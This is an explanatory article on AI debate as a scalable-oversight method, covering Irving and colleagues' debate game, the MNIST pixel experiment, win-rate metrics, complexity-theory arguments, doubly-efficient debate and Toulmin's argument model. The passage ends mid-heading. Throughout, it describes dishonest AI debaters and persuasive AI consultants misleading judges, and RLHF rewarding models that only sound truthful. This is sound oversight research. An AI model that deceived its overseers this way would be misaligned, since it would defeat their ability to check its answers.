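# AI debate before a human judge: whether structured argument can show a person that an AI is right

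## How a debate before a human judge works

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one of the answers. The judge is a person or, in many experiments, a weaker AI system standing in for one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method as a way to train systems more capable than the people who train them.

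The difficulty arises because developers train AI systems on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a language model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people giving the scores cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

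How well a person can supervise an AI system depends on the task. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block. Hardly anyone could steer a robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it succeeded, and that is enough for training on human scores. Irving and colleagues were concerned with tasks where people can't judge the result either, because the answer contains a flaw too subtle for them to notice or the behaviour is too complicated to follow. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might itself be mistaken or dishonest, so the first system has to be able to reply, and the second has to be able to answer that reply. In a debate, the two systems continue this exchange until it reaches something a person can judge.

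Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define it as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training despite human judges' limited skill and time. The phrase is also used more loosely. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, distinguish a training method, which should make honesty the system's best policy, from a check during use, which should catch false statements. Irving and colleagues designed debate as a training method, but a person can also read a debate simply to settle a question.

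### The rules of the 2018 game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater has won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each tries to make its own victory as probable as possible.

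The judge also needs to be told what counts as winning. Irving and colleagues suggest the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debates train the system through self-play, in which it practises against copies of itself. After training, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer, so a user need never see a debate.

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post for general readers that accompanied the paper, illustrates the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers "Alaska". The judge cannot tell whether a better destination exists. Bob, the second debater, answers "Bali", which sounds convincing because Bali is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered. Bob counters that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The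 debate continues until one debater no longer thinks another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

The debate ends when a debater has nothing helpful left to say, however certain the judge felt along the way. This rule matters because a judge can become certain too early. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first answer, then sure of Alaska after the passport objection, and both times it would have been too soon to decide.

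This game has several other rules that an ordinary argument lacks. A debater loses if it changes its answer. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have conceded that Bali is better than Alaska. A debater can win by refuting just one of its opponent's arguments, whereas human debating competitions penalise speakers who leave any argument unanswered. The judge should also reward a debater that admits ignorance, provided it can defend the admission. Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that no comparable advantage of Alaska offsets. The first two rules are meant to keep the debate short by limiting it to a single line of argument, which leaves out other considerations about the holiday, such as the beaches and the weather in February.

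Under the 2018 rules, both debaters may argue for the same answer, so neither has to lie. The hope is that two well-trained debaters would compete to tell the truth most convincingly. Experimenters usually assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, because they need to find out what happens when somebody argues for a falsehood. They call the first debater honest and the second dishonest, whatever either "believes". *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) still uses this design. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 receive opposing statements about a scientific or technological development and argue for three turns each, in at most 100 words a turn. They write simultaneously because in earlier work the second speaker had gained an advantage from seeing the first speaker's argument.

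Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical claim and support it partly by an analogy with complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. Debate also depends on the judge being able to check something at the end. Two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin. In the holiday example, the judge could look up how long a passport takes. When a question involves more material than a judge can read, the rules let debaters reveal small pieces of it, and Irving and colleagues insist that these pieces must be genuine.

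### The MNIST experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue in prose, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Both debaters had access to the whole image. The judge was a classifier, a program that assigns an image to one of ten digits, and it received only the few pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. The researchers had trained it to recognise digits from four or six pixels picked at random from the pen stroke.

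One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel each, and then the judge, a classifier, decided the winner by rating which of the two digits was more likely. Each debater chose its pixels by searching through 10,000 simulated continuations of the game per move, using the same judge to see how each would end. In the main version, the dishonest debater had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed. The researchers played out all nine possible lies for every image and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any of them succeeded. In another version, the dishonest debater did not name a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong.

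| Pixels revealed | Classifier's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, lie not named in advance | Debate, lie named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last two columns give the share of images on which the honest debater won. Much of the gain came from making the dishonest debater commit to one answer. An honest debater who knows that the lie is "6" can look for the pixels that a 6 would lack, but has far more to rule out if the other debater can change its lie halfway through the game. Debaters in the holiday example must stick to their destinations for the same reason.

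With six pixels, the dishonest debater still won 11.1% of the games. The classifier was especially easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only pixels of the pen stroke. The quickest way to prove that a digit is not an 8 is to show an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, but the honest debater could not reveal empty pixels. A debate in words could go wrong in the same way if its rules excluded the evidence against a lie.

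The experiment shows very little about human judges. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them, whereas nearly any sentence in an ordinary argument may be false. The classifier also had no opinion about the digit before the game began, as a person might about the subject of a debate. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. The experiment also favours debate by comparing it with pixels picked at random rather than by a single helpful or unhelpful adviser. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they could see more. Irving later asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" A debater that reasons better than its judge may need to explain steps that the judge cannot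 follow, which the pixel game does not test. OpenAI called the experiments "quite preliminary" and said that the judges should eventually be people, or models trained on people's judgements.

The team tried one version with people in every role. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that was hidden from the judge. They could say anything, true or false, and each could reveal one real pixel during the whole debate. If Alice says that a certain spot is green and Bob knows that it is not, he can expose her by revealing that pixel, so if he doesn't, he effectively admits that she is right. Alice can therefore describe the cat's green eye without using her own pixel. Bob has to claim that the green is a blade of grass, and then explain why there is no grass above or below it. The honest debater usually won in informal games, but these were not controlled experiments, and the researchers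 left formal tests to later work.

### An answer, an account, and trust in the system

A debate can convince a person of different things. The person may accept an answer, such as "Alaska" or "the digit 5", or an explanation of how something works or why the answer is right. Or they may come to trust the AI system that argued. Each of these requires different evidence, and a debate gives direct evidence only about the answer.

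The judge chooses a debater, and that debater's answer becomes the judge's answer. Experimenters can then check whether it is correct, because they use questions whose answers they already know.

An account of why an answer is right is harder to get from a debate, because the rules let the judge see only part of the reasoning. Irving and colleagues picture all the points and counterpoints that bear on a question as a tree. The full reason for an answer is the whole tree, which is too large to show to anyone, and a debate traces one path through it. If both debaters are strong, the way that path ends is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice who watches two professionals play a single game of Go has some evidence about which of them is better, but could not explain the opening move. The judge of the holiday debate likewise learns something about passports and almost nothing about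 Alaska. A debate tests only the parts of an account that one debater states and the other disputes.

*Writeup*, a later progress report on debate research, describes experiments with physics problems that require concepts the judge finds unfamiliar and confusing. In one problem, the judge must say whether a water level falls, stays the same or rises when something melts. With only three options, a judge can choose the right answer and still be badly wrong about why things float.

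Carro and colleagues tested whether judges had adopted a debater's account by asking them a new question that the account would answer. In one example, people who believe that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed judge a debate about American policy on such aircraft in the 1970s. They are then asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Believing that the aircraft flew commercially helps them answer, whereas merely knowing the right answer about policy does not. The debaters had to argue throughout from one general position, which gave judges a consistent account to adopt. Human judges' accuracy on such questions went from 50.56% to 58.43%, a change that chance could easily produce (p = 1.0).

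In many experiments the honest and dishonest debaters are copies of one AI model with different instructions, so a win for the honest side cannot show that the model is honest, because the same model also argued the dishonest side. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set out what a developer would have to establish before success at debate counted as evidence that a system is safe. The developer would have to show that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies being mostly honest, that this honesty does not decay significantly once the system is in use, and that the system is used in a setting that can tolerate the remaining mistakes. A judge's verdict does not directly establish any of these. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues did not think that anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind.

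### Convincing the judge and being right

Experiments on debate report two easily confused figures, the win rate and judge accuracy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, define the win rate as how often the judge picks a given debater's answer. (LLMs are large language models.) Because some answers are easier to defend than others, they have each debater argue both sides of every question and average the results. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge ends with the true answer. The win rate is attractive because researchers can compute it even for questions that nobody can answer.

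When two copies of the same model debate and take turns arguing each side, each wins about half the time, whether the judge is always right, always wrong or guessing at random. The judge's accuracy differs between these cases. It equals the win rate of the debater with the true answer, so the 88.9% in the pixel game is both the honest debater's win rate and the judge's accuracy.

The two figures differ most when there is no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced this setup, which they called consultancy, to compare with debate. A single expert, the consultant, argues for a randomly assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. The consultant can write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge reads about the same amount either way. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a person faces one expert that may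 be misleading them, although an ordinary AI system would probably be right more than half the time.

Suppose such an adviser makes 200 claims, half of them true, and the judge accepts 90 of the true claims and 80 of the false ones. The adviser has persuaded the judge 170 times out of 200, a win rate of 85%. The judge correctly accepted 90 claims and correctly rejected 20, so 110 of the 200 verdicts, or 55%, were right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. If we know only that the judge accepted a particular claim, the probability that it is true rises from 50% to about 53% (90 in 170). A rejection is more informative, since 20 of the 30 rejected claims were false.

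More generally, if a judge accepts a share *t* of true claims and a share *f* of false ones, and there are equal numbers of each, the adviser's win rate is (*t* + *f*)/2 and the judge's accuracy is (1 + *t* − *f*)/2. The adviser wins more often when either share rises, but the judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between them. If the adviser improves until the judge accepts 98% of true claims and 96% of false ones, its win rate rises to 97% and the judge's accuracy falls to 51%.

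Khan and colleagues made AI consultants more persuasive by generating several candidate arguments for each turn and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. The consultants improved more when arguing for wrong answers than for right ones, and as their win rate rose, the AI judge's accuracy fell. In an earlier study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants defending a false answer deceived their judges 40% of the time.

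Judge accuracy can also mislead. Sudhir and colleagues imagine an adviser that chooses its own side and a judge who believes whatever it is told. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. The credulous judge would therefore score above 90% without checking anything, and would still believe the adviser if it began to lie. Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much more persuasive a system is when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. Their measure is the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the system argues for it, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the system argues for that. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For the credulous judge it is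 zero, because that judge believes lies as readily as truths. For the adviser discussed earlier, it is about 0.12 if the acceptance rates are treated as probabilities.

They also object to consultancy as the standard of comparison. On their reading, a finding that judges do better with debate than with consultancy means that hearing both sides every time beats hearing only the wrong side half the time, which is useful to know but unsurprising. The obvious alternative is to compare the judge's verdict with the answer the judge would have given unaided. This has a weakness when the debaters can quote from a text the judge has not seen, because the judge may improve just by learning more facts. Carro and colleagues use both comparisons by including a consultancy condition and asking every judge for an answer and a confidence level before the debate, so that knowledge the judge already had does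 not count in the debate's favour.

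## Why a truthful debater is expected to win

The case for debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, training will make honesty a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

The reasoning behind the claim has four premises:

1. A false answer rests on at least one false step.
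2. The opponent can find that step.
3. The opponent can put the fault in terms that the judge can assess.
4. The judge then recognises the fault.

If all four premises hold, an honest debater can beat any lie. The honest debater can also defend a true answer, because a dishonest objection to it is itself a false claim, with a false step that the debater can expose.

### Easy and hard cases

The idea that a false answer must contain a false step is easiest to apply in arithmetic. If Alice gives the wrong total for a column of figures, and then gives subtotals for the two halves that add up to it, at least one subtotal is wrong. The idea is harder to apply when chance is involved. Suppose Alice simulates a thousand coin tosses and reports that every one came up heads. No single toss is implausible, but the whole result almost never happens. Irving and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a dishonest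 debater could choose the noise in a simulation this way, and they had no natural debate protocol that prevented it. A similar problem arises when a conclusion draws on many weak pieces of evidence, since every piece can be sound and the overall weighing still wrong.

In the holiday debate, Alice needed only one fact about passports to find the flaw in the suggestion of Bali. Finding a flaw is much harder for a debater who is weaker than the liar, which is one reason to use two copies of the same system. But equal strength may not be enough, because a dishonest debater can sometimes build a long argument whose faulty step neither side can locate. Debaters could also lose their skill at finding flaws, because once both have become honest, they get no practice at exposing lies. A debater that went back to lying could then win for a while.

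Experts can sometimes put a dispute in terms that a judge can assess without knowing the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and the two continue until they disagree about a single inference. Alice can't switch to another lemma, because she has already said where the first mistake is. The judge may never have heard of a left adjoint or a forgetful functor. But if both debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, the judge can see that the free functor must be unique too, because the inference is valid whatever the words mean. Much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody can formalise this way, and there the judge would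 have to understand the concepts themselves.

A fault is easiest to recognise when the judge can run a test. In the slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) imagine a debater who claims to have reversed the "one way" function that Bitcoin relies on, and supports the claim with impressive nonsense about quantum primes. The opponent lists some inputs and predicts that the method will fail on at least one of them. The judge runs the code and sees that it doesn't work, without needing to understand the nonsense.

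Without such a test, the judge may miss a fault even when the opponent has explained it well. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) gives the example of a simple lie that convinces people more easily than a complicated truth. The judge's prior beliefs can also interfere. And a judge may apply the rules badly. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak point, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, she should win, but the judge may still be thinking about the moving one. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, argue that even in a very simple mathematical model of debate, debaters have reasons to confuse the judge, or to stall when they are losing.

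### P, NP and PSPACE

The analogy with complexity theory sorts questions by difficulty. Some are easy to answer, some are hard to answer but easy to check once somebody has found a solution, and a third kind has no short proof. Whether the first player can force a win in a long board game is a question of the third kind, because a list of winning moves proves little if the opponent could have replied differently. With two competing debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle such questions.

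The exact definitions depend on how the work grows with the length of the question, *n*. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³.

- P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer.
- NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof of polynomial length that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. An example is whether some route through a list of cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Anyone who is given the route can add up the distances.
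- PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A hundred bits of memory can take 2¹⁰⁰ different states, more than 10³⁰, so a small memory leaves room for an enormously long calculation.

P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

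Here a polynomial-time algorithm *H* replaces the human judge. It reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements and outputs "yes" or "no". Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Statements in the debate | Condition for the answer "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) | P |
| One, by Alice | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| Two | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
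| Polynomially many | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE |

With two statements, Alice wins if she can find an *x* that makes *H* say "yes" whatever *y* Bob replies with. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many statements, solves the problem. The proof is short because mathematicians already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written in the form in the table's last row. The debaters take turns choosing values for the variables in that formula.

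Under optimal play, a debater who has a winning statement always makes it. If the true answer is "yes", Alice has a winning reply to anything Bob might say, so she wins. The judge can therefore learn the value of the whole tree of arguments from the end of one branch.

For this to work, the debaters need unlimited computing power, because the tree may be exponentially large, and they have to know how the judge would rule at the end of every branch. If Bob plays badly, Alice may win only because he missed a reply. The theorem also lets us choose *H* to suit the problem, which guarantees that the judge rules correctly at the end, but we can't choose how a person reasons. Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The results do give them hope that weak supervision need not limit how capable a supervised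 system can be.

### A case of 1,024 steps

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the starting point of a 1,024-step calculation but disagree about the result. Each step is simple enough for the judge to check, but the judge doesn't have time to check them all. At each turn, Alice states the value the calculation had reached halfway through the disputed stretch, and Bob says which half contains the error.

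Suppose Alice's result is false because she made a mistake at step 700. She gives the value after step 512, which is correct, so Bob disputes steps 513 to 1,024. She then gives the value after step 768, which is false, so he disputes steps 513 to 768. Each turn halves the disputed stretch, so after ten turns only step 700 is left, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The judge checks that step and sees that it is wrong.

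If Alice's result is false, Bob can always choose a half that contains an error, even if she also lies about the midpoints. Each disputed stretch starts from a true value and ends at a false one. If the midpoint she gives is true, the later half starts true and ends false, and if it is false, the earlier half does. If Alice's result is true and she reports every midpoint honestly, Bob ends up disputing a correct step and loses.

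Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one turn, so a calculation of about a million steps needs 20 turns. Irving and colleagues use this method to count the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. Alice states how many there are in the whole range and in its lower half, and Bob picks the half with the false count. After *n* halvings, they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

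The judge needs to read even less if Alice writes out the whole calculation at once and Bob points to the faulty step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how much the judge has to read. For a calculation made of 1,024 logic gates, each combining two bits into one, the judge reads 10 bits to learn which gate Bob means and 3 more for the gate's two inputs and its claimed output, 13 bits in total. For *s* gates the total is log₂ *s* + 3. This total measures only how much the judge reads, and a single step in a debate about a legal contract may still be difficult to judge.

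Bob has to do much more work than the judge. To say which half contains the error, he must know the true value at each midpoint, which generally means doing the calculation himself. That is easy with 1,024 steps but impossible with 2¹⁰⁰.

### Doubly-efficient debate

An honest debater who can win only by searching through every possible argument will not win in practice. In their paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore look for rules under which the honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements. "Doubly" refers to the efficiency of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater must also be more likely to win even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

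Formal models of debate can treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a query without revealing how it reached the answer. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people, while the judge actually asks people. Relying on an oracle is a reason to have two debaters. A theorem known as IP = PSPACE shows that a judge can settle any PSPACE question by interrogating a single untrusted system. The 2018 debate theorem still holds when the calculation relies on an oracle, but IP = PSPACE does not, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*.

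Chen and colleagues nevertheless find debate's assumptions unrealistic, since it needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They offer a single-system method for robust calculations, whose output stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change. The judge can then spot-check a few answers. In a fragile calculation, one false answer among thousands could change the result and escape the spot-checks. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no single-system method works for every fragile calculation.

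If people always gave the same answer to the same query, the doubly-efficient rules would just have Alice write out her working, Bob name a faulty step, and the judge check only that step. The rules let a debater or the judge cross-examine separate copies of a debater. The copies can't communicate, so they may have trouble keeping a lie consistent.

Because people disagree, the main theorem allows the oracle's answers to be random, as if each query went to a person picked at random. For each step of the working, the debate then runs as follows:

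1. Alice states the probability of a "yes" at this step.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to draw a "yes" or "no" with the stated probability.
3. Bob can stop the debate and challenge the probability.
4. If he does, the judge puts the query to many people. Alice loses if their answers differ too much from her estimate.

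If Bob never objects, the judge accepts the final result. The shared draw prevents the trick with the thousand coin tosses, because Alice can no longer pick the outcomes herself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three in four people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob challenges her, the judge asks human raters about that flaw, and Alice wins if roughly three-quarters of them say the study has it. The raters do not have to read the rest of the review.

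The theorem covers yes-or-no problems that a procedure using human judgements can solve in *T* steps, with a probability above two-thirds of being right. The procedure must also be *K*-Lipschitz. This means that if the probability of "yes" shifts by at most δ for every human judgement, the probability that the whole procedure outputs "yes" shifts by less than *K*δ. Under these conditions:

- The honest debater's computing time grows in proportion to *K*²*T* log *T*.
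- The number of human judgements grows in proportion to *K*².
- If the true answer is "yes", the judge says "yes" with probability at least 3/5, whatever the dishonest debater does. If it is "no", the judge says "yes" with probability at most 2/5.

Even if each debate has only a 3/5 chance of a correct verdict, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is right about 98% of the time.

The number of human judgements is fixed only if *K* does not grow with the length of the working. *K* does not grow if the working takes an average of many people's answers, since one mistaken answer in a thousand barely changes the average, but it does grow if the working checks whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, because a single mistake reverses the result. Even a fixed number can be very large. Under the published rules, the judge samples 192*d*² log 100 answers at the disputed step,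 where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. With *K* = 1 and a natural logarithm, that is about 20 million answers. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

A second version of the theorem lets Alice propose the solution herself, along with an argument for it. She must then be able to defend both in polynomial time. In every version, people must in principle be able to check the full working, given enough time. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and the oracle's answers define what counts as correct. Doubly-efficient debate makes it feasible to find a false step, but it assumes that people can understand the step and judge it correctly. A dishonest debater could still exploit a question that most people get wrong.

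When no such working exists, arguments whose flaw neither debater can find remain a problem. Prover-estimator debate, a later design, is meant to avoid these arguments, but it gives up counterarguments. UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) lists this among the open problems. Buhl and colleagues think that debate would also need good human input and guarantees about how thoroughly training explores.

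### Demski's argument from defeaters

Many arguments for debate assume that debaters can split a question into parts small enough for a person to judge, an assumption called factored cognition. Demski (2020) tries to do without it in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He starts from the idea that if a proposal is bad, someone can explain why to a person, and he calls such an explanation a defeater.

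An AI trained only to object would be an unreliable source of defeaters, because it could learn to argue convincingly against almost anything. Demski therefore assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters too. If an objection or a reply to it is misleading, someone can explain why. A debate could then expose bad arguments at any stage without reducing the question to elementary steps.

He also changes the scoring. After each turn, a human judge assesses the new argument as if nothing would defeat it. If it seems to decisively defeat the opponent's argument, the debater gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Suppose someone asks how to spend a $100 bill. Alice suggests a kitten. Bob objects that the person's next flat may not allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for colleagues instead. The judge is convinced, so Bob gains 1 and Alice loses 2. Alice replies that a friend would take the kitten,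 and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. She gains 1 and Bob loses 2. Bob then concedes, and both finish on −1.

The larger penalty is meant to make conceding better than lying. If the opponent will defeat an objection with probability *r*, the objection earns 1 − 2*r* points on average, so it helps the debater only when *r* is below one half. With a penalty of 1, it would earn 1 − *r*, which is never negative, so a losing debater would keep lying in case the debate ended before the opponent could reply.

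Demski compares this form of debate to NP rather than PSPACE. The judge assesses each claim on its merits, and the extra turns are meant to correct the judge's mistakes. He imagines a judge who can measure the length of a travel route but approves any route an AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without measuring it. The other debater can point out the trick, and the judge then measures the route.

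In the comments, Rohin Shah objected that true arguments might also have misleading defeaters. If every argument has some defeater that convinces the judge, the game doesn't distinguish honest debaters from dishonest ones, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Under Demski's scoring, Bob might even concede to a lie for fear of losing 2 points to a misleading reply. Demski accepted that the case for his scoring was weak and that sufficiently clever debaters could settle into dishonesty. He still hoped that honest defeaters are easier to find during training.

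### The "no indescribable hellworld" hypothesis

Demski's idea that badness can always be explained comes from Stuart Armstrong. In Armstrong's *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019), a hellworld is a world that is very bad by human standards, though it may look attractive on the surface. The hypothesis is that there is always a way to explain to a person why such a world is bad.

Armstrong doubts that a full description is always possible. People can take in only a limited number of descriptions, and fewer still without their values changing, so a powerful AI could deliberately build a world whose horrors are too complex to describe. But a violation of human values that nobody could even summarise seems to him "almost definitionally impossible". Those values come from people, so a trustworthy AI should be able to indicate which value the world violates and how that value follows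 from what people care about.

A person may accept an AI's summary because the AI is trustworthy, but Armstrong suspects that anyone who could build a trustworthy AI would already have solved the problem of making AI safe. The judge of a debate can't assume that either debater is trustworthy, so a debater's explanation has to be convincing by itself.

The hypothesis would be false if there were even one terrible world whose badness nobody could explain to a person. The explanation might be too long for anyone to follow. It might change the listener's values along the way, as a ten-year lecture probably would. Or it might depend on an experience that people can't conceive of. One commenter imagined a world that looks like ours, but in which animals and people who cannot speak suffer far more than anything has ever suffered on Earth. The reply was that the commenter had just described that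 world, so it could not be a counterexample. The same is true of any example that someone can put into words, which makes the hypothesis very hard to refute even if it is false.

Debate could fail even if the hypothesis is true. The explanation might take longer to give than the debate allows, or the judge might find it less convincing than the best false reply.

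## Toulmin's parts of an argument and a debater that uses them

Two debaters can contradict each other for several turns before anyone sees what they disagree about. They may accept the same facts and draw different conclusions from them, or accept the same general rule and dispute whether this case is an exception to it. A judge who can't tell these situations apart has little basis for a decision except which side sounds better. The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin devised a layout for arguments that separates facts, rules and exceptions, and a debate format could require both debaters to use it.

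### The six parts

Toulmin published his scheme in *The Uses of Argument* in 1958. Verheij (2009) recounts in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* that Toulmin was attacking an assumption common among philosophers of his time, that any significant argument could take the form of a proof in geometry. He compared arguments instead to legal cases, in which someone makes a claim and has to defend it when challenged. Most parts of the scheme are answers to questions a challenger might ask.

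| Part | Question | Toulmin's example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What are you asserting? | Harry is a British subject. |
| Grounds | What have you got to go on? | Harry was born in Bermuda. |
| Warrant | How do you get there? | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. |
| Backing | Why does that rule hold? | The laws on British nationality |
| Qualifier | How strong is the claim? | "Presumably" |
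| Rebuttal | When would the rule not apply? | Harry's parents were foreigners, or he has become an American citizen. |

A rebuttal in Toulmin's scheme is an exception that the person making the claim can list in advance, rather than an opponent's reply, as in everyday English.

Toulmin separated exceptions from grounds because grounds alone can create a presumption. Harry's birth in Bermuda is enough to presume that he is British. Showing that his parents were not foreigners only removes one possible objection, so someone who claims that Harry is British doesn't have to investigate his parents first. In a debate, the opponent would then have to show that an exception applies.

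Most practical arguments need a qualifier, even some that look like proofs. Suppose somebody reasons that all of Jack's sisters have red hair, that Anne is one of Jack's sisters, and that Anne therefore has red hair. Unless the speaker can see all the sisters now, he knows only that they had red hair when people last looked. Anne may have dyed her hair since then, or it may have gone white.

### Why a warrant is not another premise

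A warrant is the rule that permits the step from the grounds to the claim. Textbooks often present it as a second kind of premise, alongside the grounds. Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, argues that this removes what is distinctive about it, since a premise is something from which the conclusion follows. The same sentence can be either a ground or a warrant. "All the children in this class have been vaccinated" is a ground when it reports what somebody found in the records, and a warrant when it permits the step from "she is in this class" to "she has been vaccinated."

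The difference matters most when the arguer leaves the rule unstated. Analysts usually look for a missing premise that makes the argument logically valid. The weakest such premise is "It is not the case that Harry was born in Bermuda and is not British." This concerns only Harry, so an opponent can hardly test it without already knowing whether he is British. A warrant is general, so one that covers Harry also covers Jane, Sarah and George, who were born in Bermuda too, and any of them might be a counterexample.

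An argument usually has several possible warrants. Hitchcock takes the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The warrant could be that anything no more dangerous than alcohol should be legal, or that anything no more dangerous than some other legal thing should be. He thinks we should ask whether any of the possible warrants is justified, not which one the argument really assumes. But a dishonest debater could then switch warrants whenever the opponent found a counterexample. Making debaters state their warrants in advance would prevent this, as naming the lie in advance did in the MNIST experiment.

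Van Eemeren, Grootendorst and Kruiger objected in 1984 that nobody can tell grounds from warrants in practice. Hitchcock tested this on 50 arguments picked at random from scholarly books in a university library. He had no difficulty finding a warrant for 49 of them, though some of the warrants were hard to put into comprehensible English. This is decent evidence that the distinction is usable, but Hitchcock made the judgements himself and was defending the distinction.

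The same critics also imagined a speaker who reverses the usual order. She cites the rule about Bermuda when asked what she has to go on, and Harry's birth there when asked how she gets from the rule to her claim. Her warrant now seems to be a particular fact. Hitchcock replies that this fact is logically equivalent to the general rule that whatever is true of a man born in Bermuda is true of Harry. His reply preserves Toulmin's definition, but it also means that a statement's wording doesn't show whether it is a ground or a warrant.

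Hitchcock partly accepts two objections by James Freeman. The first is that general rules can be grounds. A driving instructor might tell students not to brake on an icy road because braking locks the wheels and a car with locked wheels won't turn. Both reasons are general rules, and at least one of them must be a ground. The second is that most written arguments contain no warrant, so an analyst who adds one may distort them. Hitchcock agrees, and concludes that finding the warrant is part of evaluating an argument rather than describing it. Neither objection is a strong reason against using warrants in a debate, because the debater can answer questions. Freeman conceded that asking the arguer would settle which statement is the ground and which is the warrant.

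### Why backing differs from field to field

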